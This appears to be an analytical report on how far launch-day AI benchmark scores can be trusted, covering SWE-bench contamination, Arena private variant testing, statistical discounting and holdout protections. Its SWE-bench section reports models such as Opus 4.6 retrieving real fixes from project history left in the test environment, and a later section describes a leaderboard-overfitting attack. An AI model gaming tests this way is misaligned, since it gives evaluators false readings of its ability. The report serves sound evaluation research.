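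These comparisons are less reliable when the two scores come from different models. Morph, for example, illustrates the gap between developers' results and Scale's by comparing 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 with 51.9% for Opus 4.6. Part of that 17-point difference is presumably the improvement from one model to the next. CAIS lists a reported score of 53.4% for Opus 4.6, which would be a proper match for CAIS's own result of 56.7%, but Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* says that Anthropic never published such a score.

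SWE-rebench, a leaderboard from the cloud company Nebius, reduces contamination by collecting new tasks from recent GitHub activity. It runs all models in the same harness and marks results where a task is older than the model. A developer's score on Verified can't be compared directly with a score on these tasks, because the tasks, their difficulty and the harness all differ. Comparing models on the same batch is more useful, although with 50 tasks a 60% score has a standard error of about 7 points.

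### Answers left in the test environment

A model can also find the answer during the test. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes IQuest-Coder, an open model with 40 billion parameters that beat much larger models on SWE-bench at launch. Its test environment contained each project's complete history, including changes programmers made after the problem was reported. The model looked up the real fixes there instead of working out its own.

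A developer known as Xeophon spotted the fault and posted about it on X, apparently within days of the release. By then the score had attracted a lot of attention. An independent rerun in the same environment would have confirmed the score, so finding the fault required reading what the model had done.

The same weakness affected Pro. According to Morph, a bug report in March 2026 found that Claude Opus 4.6 had used the project history in 21 of 100 Pro tasks when it ran in mini-SWE-agent, the harness behind Scale's top scores. The harness's maintainers closed the report six days later. In May, the company Datacurve said it had caught Opus 4.6 and 4.7 using the history in more than 12% of the tasks it reviewed, but it did not flag GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Scale has not said whether it produced its published scores before or after the repair.

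Opus 4.6 could have solved some of those tasks without looking, so the 21% does not mean that its score was 21 points too high. CAIS hid the project history and blocked access to GitHub, yet its score for Opus 4.6 was 56.7%, higher than Scale's 51.9%. Other differences between the two setups evidently mattered more than any help the model got from the history. CAIS warns that its precautions may be incomplete because a more capable model might find another way to the answers.

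## Do Arena ratings fall after release?

Unlike SWE-bench, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena) has no fixed set of tasks. Its users write new prompts every day and vote on the answers, so a lucky rating should fall as more votes come in. In 2025, Arena and a group of researchers publicly disagreed about how large this fall could be. The researchers estimated that a developer could gain about 100 points by privately testing many versions of a model and releasing the best. Arena estimated about 11. They disagreed mostly because they were measuring different things.

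### How votes become a rating

An Arena user writes a prompt and gets two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The user picks one, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and then sees the models' names. Arena doesn't rank models by the share of votes they win, because a model that had mostly met weak opponents would come out too high. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model one rating and predicts votes from the difference between two ratings:

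chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Arena's software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each side. A model with a 10-point lead should win 51.4% of the votes, one with a 50-point lead 57.1%, and one with a 100-point lead 64.0%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, give a simple formula for the noise in a rating. For a model with n votes against equally good opponents,

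standard error = 347.4 / √n

The standard error is then 11.0 points after 1,000 votes, 6.3 after 3,000 and 3.5 after 10,000. The formula ignores ties, which make the votes less variable. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that 35% of votes between unrelated models were ties, which would make the standard error about a fifth smaller. But it also found that decisive votes varied more than the Bradley-Terry model assumes, which would make the standard error larger. Their variance was 1.71 times as large as expected in 2023 and 2024, and 1.13 times in 2025. For a model with 3,000 votes in 2025, a standard error of about 6 points is therefore a reasonable estimate.

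Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes can change which model ranks first.

### Twenty-seven versions from Meta

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. It gives each developer the results privately, and the developer can then release whichever version did best. Singh and colleagues tried to find out how common this was. Eight of the 13 worked at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 battles, as Arena calls its two-model comparisons, and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. (Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so this should not have affected the ratings.)

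*The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes 27 private models to Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, ten to Google and seven to Amazon, but none to academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that work with images. The paper's conference abstract adds that one developer tested 27 variants before making public one that ranked second.

The count relies on the models' answers about their own origin. Seven of Meta's 27 models named Meta four times or fewer, and a model that another company built on Meta's Llama might also name Meta. But Arena did not dispute the number in its reply.

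Singh and colleagues also point to how quickly the leader changed in November 2024. A Google model took first place on 14 November, an OpenAI model on 20 November and another Google model the next day. They argue that a company could hardly have developed a new model in that week, so Google was probably testing several at once.

To estimate the benefit, they simulated a developer whose variants have an average rating of 1200 and who releases the highest scorer. In the first version of the paper, the gain was about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical response, gives this as the result for 20 variants, while a summary in the newsletter The Sequence gives it for ten. The revised paper simulates individual battles, calculates ratings from them and reports a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. (One of its summary boxes still has the old figure of 100 points for ten.)

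Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on the real site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

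### Arena's reply

Arena replied that the 100-point figure was not based on its data. The original simulation drew ratings from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and a wider curve would have produced a larger gain. Arena ran its own simulation, which started from real votes and used identical variants. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes, the highest-scoring one was rated about 11 points too high. Arena added that this error shrinks towards zero as new users vote.

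Arena also objected to the conclusion drawn from the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, because their confidence intervals overlap. The intervals extend about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points for each rating and 15 for the difference. Two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. Arena is right that a gap of that size is ordinary noise, but a developer who can submit the same model twice and keep the better result still gains about 6 points on average in this case.

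The 38-point gap between the two larger models is about 2.2 standard errors, so the models probably differed in quality. Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as extremes. If they chose this pair because the gap was wide, the gap would probably narrow with new votes.

Arena's most important argument was that choosing a better variant is a real gain. Developers normally finish with several candidates, and Arena thinks a good benchmark should help them find the best one. It also denied giving large companies special treatment. Its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, any developer could submit variants if Arena had capacity, and Cohere itself had tested nine models since January 2025. Singh and colleagues believe that only some developers knew they could test several variants at once. Willison, a software developer and blogger, knew that Arena allowed previews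 but was surprised by the scale of the testing.

### Separating luck from real differences

With a standard error of 6.3 points and independent errors, the top-rated of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues give 17.7 points for the same case, but their formula gives an upper limit. Ties could explain most of the difference between 14 points and Arena's figure, since a standard error one-fifth smaller would reduce the 14 points to 11.5. With 27 identical variants, the number Meta tested, the top rating would be about 13 points too high.

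Real variants differ in quality, so the winner's lead reflects both quality and luck. The table applies the earlier winner's curse formula to 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

| Standard deviation of the variants' true ratings | Winner's lead over the average variant | Part due to luck | Part that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 14.3 | 14.3 | 0 |
| 5 points | 18.2 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 10 points | 26.6 | 7.6 | 19.0 |
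| 20 points | 47.2 | 4.3 | 42.9 |

When the variants differ more, a developer gains more from testing them, and a smaller share of that gain is luck. If the variants differ with a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner would on average lose about 4 points of its 47-point gain as new votes came in.

The same applies to the revised simulation. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that their measured ratings have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant had 3,000 votes, only about 3 of the 50 points would be luck. The 50-point figure estimates the total advantage of private testing, while Arena's 11-point figure estimates the luck when the variants are identical. Nobody outside the companies knows how much their variants really differ, so the total advantage could be much larger or smaller than 50 points. The luck is easier to bound, because it is greatest when the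 variants are identical. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, regression to the mean should average no more than about 14 points.

Singh and colleagues' complaint about fairness would hold even if ratings did not regress. In another of their simulations, a developer with weaker models on average overtakes a stronger rival by testing many variants while the rival submits one. The released model's rating is accurate, but the ranking of the two companies partly reflects how many variants each submitted.

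The variant that Arena's voters like best may also not be the best at other tasks. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0 to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI rather than by human voters, so the result may not carry over to Arena's ratings. If it does, new votes would not remove the gain, because new voters would bring similar prompts and preferences.

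### How quickly the luck fades

A model's launch-day rating may include no new votes. Before the dispute, Arena listed a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. The developer could have used all of these votes to choose the model.

If Arena then pools the new votes with the old ones, the overstatement shrinks roughly in proportion:

remaining overstatement = initial overstatement × old votes / (old votes + new votes)

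With 3,000 old votes, 2,000 new ones reduce an 11-point bias to 6.6 points. It takes 7,000 new votes to reduce it to 3.3 points and 30,000 to reduce it to 1 point. Popular models do collect votes on that scale. BestHub's *2026 AI Model Leaderboards* lists over 25,000 for Gemini 3 Pro in early 2026. But Arena's claim that the bias "quickly goes to zero" is too optimistic for a model with only a few thousand new votes.

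Dropping the old votes removes the bias immediately but makes the rating noisier. The standard error is 7.8 points from the 2,000 new votes alone, compared with 4.9 from all 5,000. The new votes alone are still the better test of whether the launch rating was too high, because the pooled rating includes the luck in the old votes.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known fall on Arena came from ranking two different versions of a model, not from luck. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, a version of its Maverick model ranked near the top. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena explained that this was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it released more than 2,000 battle results for the public to examine.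 It also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where that version ranked far lower.

Meta may have chosen the experimental version partly because of a lucky score, but the top score among 27 identical variants would be only about 13 points too high, far less than the drop. The drop could happen without the experimental version's own rating falling. More votes would probably have confirmed that users liked that version, but its rating would still have been misleading about the model people could download.

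### Preliminary scores

In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena promised to mark a new model's rating as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The mark would stay until the released model had 2,000 new votes. Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag on 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, applies the tag to any model that collected votes anonymously before its release, however many variants the developer tested. Arena removes the tag after "enough fresh votes", but the policy doesn't specify how many, or whether the pre-release votes still count towards the rating afterwards. Arena has discarded early votes at least once. In July 2026, about a month after first listing Claude Fable 5, it recalculated the model's ratings on four leaderboards using only votes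 from 1 July onwards. The changelog doesn't include a reason.

Arena also has rules to prevent a repeat of the Maverick case. A developer can list a preliminary score on the leaderboard shortly before a model's general release, but only if it confirms in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the result.

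Developers can still test several unreleased variants, withdraw any of them and keep the results private. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every result and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. With 3,000 votes each, the best of three identical variants would be rated about 5 points too high, compared with 14 for the best of 50. Arena now lists models with as few as 1,000 votes, and at that number the best of 50 would be rated about 25 points too high.

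### Evidence from rating histories

Arena has released the full history of its leaderboards as a public dataset, so researchers should be able to compare models' first ratings with their later ones. Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison. Arena and sites that copy or report its results provide both first and later ratings for a few leading models.

Cherry AI copied Arena's ratings in its *Model Leaderboard* (2025) on 12 June 2025, and again on 25 June. For Grok 4.1 Thinking, LLM Stats' *LMArena Text Leaderboard* gives xAI's own figure, and BestHub gives a later one. For Claude Opus 4.6, AI Info Trend's *Which AI Model Reigns Supreme in 2026?* lists ratings with and without extended reasoning, and Arena gives a later rating at high reasoning effort.

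| Model | Earlier rating | Later rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's leading model, June 2025 | 1478 | 1477 | −1 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 1483 | 1477 | −6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1501 or 1502 | 1505 | +3 or +4 |

None of these changes is large, and they are not all in the same direction. But three models are too few to reveal an average fall of 5 or 10 points. The earlier ratings for Google's model and Opus 4.6 also included thousands of votes, so some of any initial luck may already have averaged out.

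Pooling old and new votes also makes the changes look smaller. Google's model had 7,343 votes on the first date and 12,327 on the second. For the combined rating to fall by one point, the model's rating from the new votes alone must be about 2.5 points lower than its rating from the old votes. The standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 10.

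### Why ratings drift for other reasons

Ratings can also change by much more than selection would explain. *CHARM* (2025), which uses Arena ratings to correct automated judges of AI answers, reports that two existing models' ratings rose by 43 and 62 points between two versions of the leaderboard.

Part of such a rise may be meaningless, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between ratings, so Arena has to fix the scale somewhere. For comparisons over time, it holds one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points (LMArena, 2025). If users start to write prompts that Mixtral handles badly, the other models' ratings go up even if those models haven't changed. This can't fully explain the CHARM example, however, because one of the two models also gained 19 points relative to the other.

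Changes to the website affect some models' ratings more than others. In May 2025, Arena launched an interface that lets users continue a conversation after voting. Two newly drawn models then receive the previous round's winning answer as context. Including votes from these later rounds lowered the ratings of all Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the released Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini models did better when the earlier answer came from another Gemini model, so their ratings probably fell more because of the new format than because of luck in earlier votes.

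Voters change as well. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. In 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose when the same person judged the same pair again later. But the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, so people had become harder to please while still preferring the same models.

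This could still lower a leading model's rating if "both are bad" votes count as ties. Suppose a model wins 60% of decisive votes against a weaker one, and ordinary ties make up 20% of all votes. If "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3% of the total, the model's lead would fall from about 45 points to 40. A fall of that size could easily look like regression to the mean.

A model's rating also depends on its opponents. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between two versions of the same model are more one-sided than their ratings imply. Where the ratings predict that the better version will win 70% of the time, it wins about 76%. How often a model is paired with other versions of itself therefore slightly affects its rating, and this frequency changes as Arena adds and retires models.

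Arena also revises how it calculates ratings. It began filtering out users with abnormal voting patterns in September 2025 and applied its filters more consistently from January 2026. In May 2026 it added votes from battles it had inserted into ordinary chats, which tend to have longer and harder prompts, and warned that this would shift some scores slightly. Arena updated the rating of one image model, gpt-image-2, two weeks after listing it and said the new figure reflected its full user base, so the early voters may have been an unusual group.

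These changes make it risky to treat a falling rating as evidence about the model itself. *Arena AI Model ELO History*, by mayerwin, charts each company's highest-rated flagship model over time and presents declines as signs that companies have degraded their models. But a chart that follows the highest-rated model will tend to select models whose ratings are high partly by luck, and those ratings can fall without any change to the model.

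A better test would compare each new model's launch rating with a rating calculated from votes cast after its release. Measuring both against the same older models, whose weights have not changed, would allow for drift. If private testing produces lucky ratings, then ratings should fall further for models chosen from many similar variants than for models that developers submitted once. Researchers could check this only if Arena disclosed how many variants each developer had tested.

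## How large a discount should an evaluator apply?

No single percentage suits every launch-day score. The right discount depends on the length of the test, the number of results the developer could choose from, and what the evaluator already knew about the model. An evaluator can work it out for each launch in six steps:

1. Find out how many items the test has, whether they come in groups, and how many times the developer ran it.
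2. Calculate an interval for the score.
3. Count the settings, model versions and tests from which the developer could have picked this result, and subtract the expected gain from picking.
4. Shrink what is left towards a prior, which is a forecast from the model's predecessor and its results on other tests.
5. Write down separate ranges for setup and contamination.
6. Update the estimate when someone reruns the test or tries the model on fresh items.

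Steps 1 to 4 give a numerical estimate of the effect of luck. No formula gives the effects in step 5, so the evaluator has to estimate them from similar cases. Keeping the two estimates separate shows which part of the uncertainty a rerun could resolve.

### Calculating the interval

The simplest standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), assumes independent items. When items come in groups, Miller recommends a clustered standard error:

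clustered standard error = √( SE² + S / n² )

Here SE is the simple standard error. For every pair of items from the same group, the two items' differences from the average score are multiplied together, and S is twice the sum of these products. If the model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, clustering raises the standard error from 0.86 points to 1.62. On RACE-H, where about three questions share a passage, it rises only from 0.46 to 0.51.

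An outsider with only the published score can't calculate S, so the most cautious choice is to count each group as one item, which would roughly triple MGSM's simple error. Published error bars may also need widening. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

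Repeated runs help up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, two models take the same 198-item test, and the smallest gap it would detect 80% of the time falls from 13.2 points to 7.5 if each model answers every item ten times. In another example, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 969 items even with no randomness in the answers. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, because this changes the model's behaviour and can turn noise that averages out over repeated runs into noise that doesn't.

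Short tests need a different confidence interval. The usual one, 1.96 standard errors either way, relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 items with known true scores. At 100 items, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. The formula fails for a perfect score, because p(1 − p) is then zero and the interval has no width.

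Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for a single score on independent items:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96, so the formula has nearly the same effect as adding two right answers and two wrong ones before calculating. A model that gets 30 out of 30 has an interval from 89% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every true score as equally likely gives almost the same result. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian methods for grouped items and for comparing two models on a short test.

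### Counting the choices

The expected gain from picking the best of several equal candidates is c × σ × √(1 − ρ), where c depends on the number of candidates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A rough count of candidates is enough because c rises slowly, from 1.27 for six candidates to 1.63 for twelve. The correlation matters more. Several settings of one model share nearly all the luck that comes from which items are on the test, so picking among them mostly selects for luck in the answers.

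If item-by-item results for every candidate are available, resampling is better than the formula. In the simulation where Xu and colleagues' main method cut the winner's average error to 0.21 points, resampling as many items as the benchmark contains left an average error of 0.46 points. Repeatedly choosing the winner on a random half of the items and scoring it on the other half left only 0.06 points. But the size of that correction varied more between simulated leaderboards, so its typical error on a single leaderboard was slightly larger than the main method's (1.64 points against 1.55).

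Shrinking towards the average of the whole leaderboard, known as empirical Bayes, did worst. Its main weakness is that weak entries widen the spread, and a prior for the particular model avoids this. Results for rejected settings are usually unpublished on launch day, so an evaluator will need the formula and a prior.

Claims that one model beats others need a further correction, because every comparison is another chance to find a difference by luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the usual 5% level produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%. On real results for six small models and 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs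 differed significantly before the correction and three after it.

The same applies to a launch table. If a new model is exactly as good as its rival on 20 unrelated tests, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level is 64%. A developer who highlights one win out of 20 should meet a threshold of 0.25% instead. (The Python library *evalci* (2026) packages calculations of this kind for language-model tests, though every method in it is decades old.)

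### Building the prior

The prior needs a centre, m, and a spread, τ. A reasonable starting value for m is the predecessor's score plus the usual gain between releases. If that score comes from the same test, it may include some of the same luck with the items, so the new model's results on other tests are a useful check.

Those tests differ in difficulty, and some nearly duplicate each other. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, deal with both problems. They collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. Only about a tenth of the possible combinations had a score. For each benchmark they fitted a curve:

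expected score = Φ( a × (ability − b) )

Here Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a point, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. An evaluator can estimate a new model's ability from its other tests, then use the formula to calculate m, its expected score on the launch benchmark. The size of the formula's past errors gives τ.

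Lin and Lin handle near-duplicate benchmarks by reducing a benchmark's weight when others have similar descriptions. They call this problem multiplicity, but it differs from the one Bonferroni's correction addresses. In their main experiment, adding four copies of a benchmark moved models an average of 1.95 places in the overall ranking with equal weights and 0.63 places with the reduced weights. When only a quarter of the models with the original score also had scores for the copies, the reduced weights did slightly worse than equal weights. Calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks it had scores for, fixed this.

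The weights made the ranking more stable, but hardly changed how well it predicted results on benchmarks left out of the calculation. Using the full collection of benchmarks instead of a selected ten raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.77 to 0.80, but this gain was no longer statistically significant after Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks with unresolved differences in settings. An evaluator should therefore use every comparable test, give near-duplicates less weight, and not worry much about the exact weights. A prior based on developers' own scores will include any inflation those scores share.

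Even a rough prior can improve a forecast. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) describes a competition in which a program predicted AI systems' results on hidden benchmarks before seeing any graded answers. Guessing 50% every time gives a Brier score (the average squared error of a probability forecast) of 0.250. Starting from a language model's estimate of each system lowered the score to 0.199 and improved the forecast in 33 of 39 cases.

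### A launch on 198 items

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scored 85% on a 198-item science test, two points ahead of a rival. The model got 168 items right and the rival got 164. According to a footnote, the model's score was the best from six settings, each run once. A company wants to use the model if its true score is at least 80%.

The items are independent, and the Wilson interval runs from 79.2% to 89.2%. The usual formula gives 79.9% to 89.8%, so the choice of interval hardly matters for a benchmark of this length.

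The next correction is for choosing the best of six settings. GPT-5's results on GPQA Diamond, which also has 198 items, suggested that randomness in the answers makes up about 30% of the variance of a single run. If that holds here, this randomness has a standard error of 1.4 points. The best score from six equally good settings would then be about 1.8 points too high (1.27 × 1.4), and subtracting that leaves 83.2%. The true inflation is probably smaller, because some settings are usually worse than others and are unlikely to score highest.

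For the prior, suppose that the predecessor scored 74%, that the developer's new releases usually add about four points, and that the model's other results also point to 78%. Past forecasts of this kind had a typical error of four points. So m is 78 and τ is 4. With a σ of 2.8 points, the shrinkage formula gives the score a weight of 0.68, and the forecast is

78 + 0.68 × (83.2 − 78) = 81.5%

The 95% range for the true score is 77% to 86%, and the chance that it is at least 80% is about 75%. The total discount is 3.5 points, about half of it because the developer reported only the highest of six scores and half from shrinkage. These two corrections don't count the same luck twice, because the prior describes the model, all six settings measure that one model, and the shrinkage formula makes no allowance for the five lower scores the developer left out.

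The lead over the rival is much weaker evidence. Because both models answered the same items, the evaluator should use a paired standard error, which depends only on the items where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 26 items, with the new model right on 15 and the rival right on 11. The standard error of the lead is then about √26/198, or 2.6 points, compared with 3.7 if the two scores are treated as unrelated. The 95% range for the lead is −3 to +7 points. An evaluator with no prior view would put the chance that the new model is better at 78%. Subtracting 1.8 points from the lead for the choice of setting reduces this to 53%, unless the rival's score was also the best of several.

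The last two adjustments are for setup and contamination. Developers' scores on GPQA Diamond were mostly within two points of Epoch AI's, so the evaluator might allow zero to two points for setup. The test has been public for two years, but leading general models lost little on fresh school mathematics problems, so an allowance of zero to three points for contamination seems reasonable for such a model. If both effects are at the top of their ranges, the forecast falls to 76.5%. The company has a fairly good reason to try the model, but not a strong enough reason to skip its own test.

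### The same launch on 30 items

A single run on 30 items can't score 85%, since 25 correct answers give 83.3% and 26 give 86.7%. Suppose instead that the developer ran each of the six settings ten times and reported the best average. The two-point lead then means about half an item more correct per run, on average.

Averaging ten runs reduces the effect of randomness in the answers, so picking the best of six settings adds only about 1.4 points to the score, compared with about 4.5 if each setting had been run once. But the choice of items still contributes a standard error of more than 6 points, so the score's weight falls to 0.29. The forecast is 78 + 0.29 × (83.6 − 78), or 79.6%.

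| | 198 items, one run | 30 items, average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 85% | 85% |
| Subtracted for the best of six | 1.8 points | 1.4 points |
| Weight on the score | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Forecast for fresh items | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| 95% range of the forecast | 77% to 86% | 73% to 86% |
| Chance of a true score of at least 80% | 75% | 45% |
| 95% range of the lead | −3 to +7 points | −7 to +11 points |

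The short test's score is now based on 300 graded answers, compared with 198 for the long test, but it is much weaker evidence. The company's chance of getting the model it needs drops below one half, and the forecast is only 1.6 points above what the evaluator expected before the launch, so the short test's result gives little reason to change plans.

### Updating the estimate

Suppose an outsider reruns the 198-item test 16 times at the winning setting and gets an average of 83%. The evaluator should use this score instead of the developer's and drop the 1.8-point subtraction, because nobody picked the new result for being high. The forecast becomes 81.7%, almost the same as before. The rerun removes most of the doubt about the setup and most of the effect of luck in the model's answers, but it uses the same items, so it can't show whether they happened to favor the model.

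Fresh items are more informative. If the model then gets 80% on 300 new items of the same kind and difficulty, the evaluator can average the two estimates, weighting each by one over its variance. The forecast becomes 81%, with a range of 78% to 84%.

Averaging would be a mistake if the model had scored 70% on the new items, because that result is about 3.5 standard errors below the forecast, too far to attribute to chance. Either the new items are harder or the old score was inflated, and running older models on both sets would help show which.

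### Making the discount unnecessary

A developer can avoid the discount for picking the best result by fixing the setting, harness, items and number of runs before the test. It should also decide in advance what counts as a real difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adopts this kind of design from earlier work by Kaplan. It sets in advance how small a difference must be to be treated as no difference, and it compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise.

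A developer who wants to try several settings can choose one using half of the items and report its score on the other half. This removes the bias from picking, but a 99-item half has a standard error of about 3.6 points instead of 2.5. In the invented launch, that increase reduces accuracy more than the bias did. A better method there is to choose the setting on all 198 items, run it once more and report only the second run. Luck in which items are on the test affects all six settings mostly alike, so the bias from picking comes mostly from luck in the answers, which a new run removes. Splitting the items is safer when comparing very different models or harnesses, which may suit different items.

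Neither method is enough when a developer repeatedly tests against the same private items, since each score reveals something about the answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on a leaderboard for yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by taking the majority answer for each question. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random lists, the combined list should score about 61%, but it would still get only 50% on new questions.

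Their remedy, the Ladder, limits what the entrant learns:

1. The leaderboard scores a new submission privately.
2. If the score beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, the leaderboard publishes it.
3. Otherwise it shows the previous best again.

One version of the Ladder needs no tuning and requires a new entry to beat the previous best by one paired standard error. That is about 1.4 points if the two entries disagree on 50 tasks of a 500-task benchmark. The median increase in the SWE-bench Verified record in 2025 was 0.8 points, so a single Ladder for first place would probably have rejected most of those records.

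Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard, so honest entrants lost little. They suggest that heavy reuse of a test may sometimes do little harm because people who react only to clear improvements already follow the Ladder's rule. The Ladder is weaker against an entrant with many accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

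*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout, in which the developer has one set of items and an organiser keeps another private. For each model, the organiser compares the scores on the two sets. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, such as one point with some random noise added, the organiser returns the score on the developer's own set. If they differ by more, the organiser returns the private score with noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the organiser stops answering. A developer whose model does equally well on both sets learns almost nothing about the private items and can keep asking. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a stricter version that answers only yes or no.

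The guarantees for these methods require far more items than most language-model benchmarks have. For 100 queries and the smallest possible budget, the theorem of Dwork and colleagues requires about 5.5 million items to keep every answer within five points with 95% confidence. The Ladder's guarantee requires tens of thousands of items for an error of ten points. These are worst-case figures, and both methods should reduce tuning to the test even when it has far fewer items, but an evaluator can't rely on the proofs for a 500-item benchmark.

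These protections deal only with picking and tuning. A fully protected score can still come from a setup that customers won't use. It can also include luck with the items, so shrinkage is still useful for a short test.

### When a discount misleads

A discount penalises real breakthroughs when the prior is too narrow. Suppose the model in the example had scored 96% on the 198 items. The formula would reduce this to about 92%, but a score that high is four standard deviations above what the evaluator expected. That should happen less than once in 10,000 launches, so it is far more likely that the prior was wrong. A sensible safeguard is to limit the discount to one standard error, which here would give a forecast of about 94.6%. Efron and Morris used a similar limit for exceptional baseball players. The evaluator should also check for contamination, which could also produce such a high score.

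The objection is much weaker on a 30-item test. The same model would score 29 out of 30 by luck about once in 100 launches, and developers release well over 100 models a year. Some scores like this will reflect breakthroughs and others luck, and an evaluator can't tell which from the first test alone. The discount on a true breakthrough is also temporary, because testing the model on a few hundred new items would remove most of it.

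A predecessor's score alone is a poor guide when progress is fast, so m should include the recent rate of progress and τ should include the uncertainty about it. GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor by 55 points on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, so a prior with a spread of four points around the old score would have been far too narrow. If the invented developer's recent releases had added about ten points each, give or take eight, m would be 84 and τ would be 8. The forecast for the 198-item test would then be 83.3%, and nearly all of the remaining discount would come from picking the best of six settings rather than from the predecessor's score.

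Predecessors are a better guide when scores move slowly, as they did on SWE-bench Verified in 2025. An evaluator can find out which case applies by recording forecasts and comparing them with later scores on fresh items. If most later scores are higher than the forecasts, m is too low. If later scores fall outside the stated ranges in both directions, τ is too small.

Bowyer and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the choice of an informative prior can be arbitrary and introduce bias. They use a prior that treats all true scores as equally likely, so only the test results determine the interval. That is the better choice for a public report of test results, because readers may not share the evaluator's expectations. Someone deciding whether to buy the model needs a forecast, though, and ignoring what is known about its predecessor would make that forecast worse. An evaluator who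 publishes both the plain interval and the shrunken forecast, along with m and τ, lets readers substitute their own prior.

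## How should policymakers use early results?

What a government should do with a new model depends on both the forecast of its true score and the consequences of a mistake. A ministry that trusts an inflated score will overpay for software, while a regulator that dismisses a high score on a test of dangerous abilities as luck may miss a real threat.

### Two decisions, two kinds of mistake

In the invented launch, the published score is 85% and the forecast after the discount is 81.5%. A hypothetical agency has a system that scores 80%. Each extra point would save it $100,000, but the new model costs $300,000 more. If the model scores 85%, the agency saves $500,000, for a net gain of $200,000. If it scores 81.5%, the agency saves only $150,000, for a net loss of $150,000. Based on the forecast, the agency should not buy the model.

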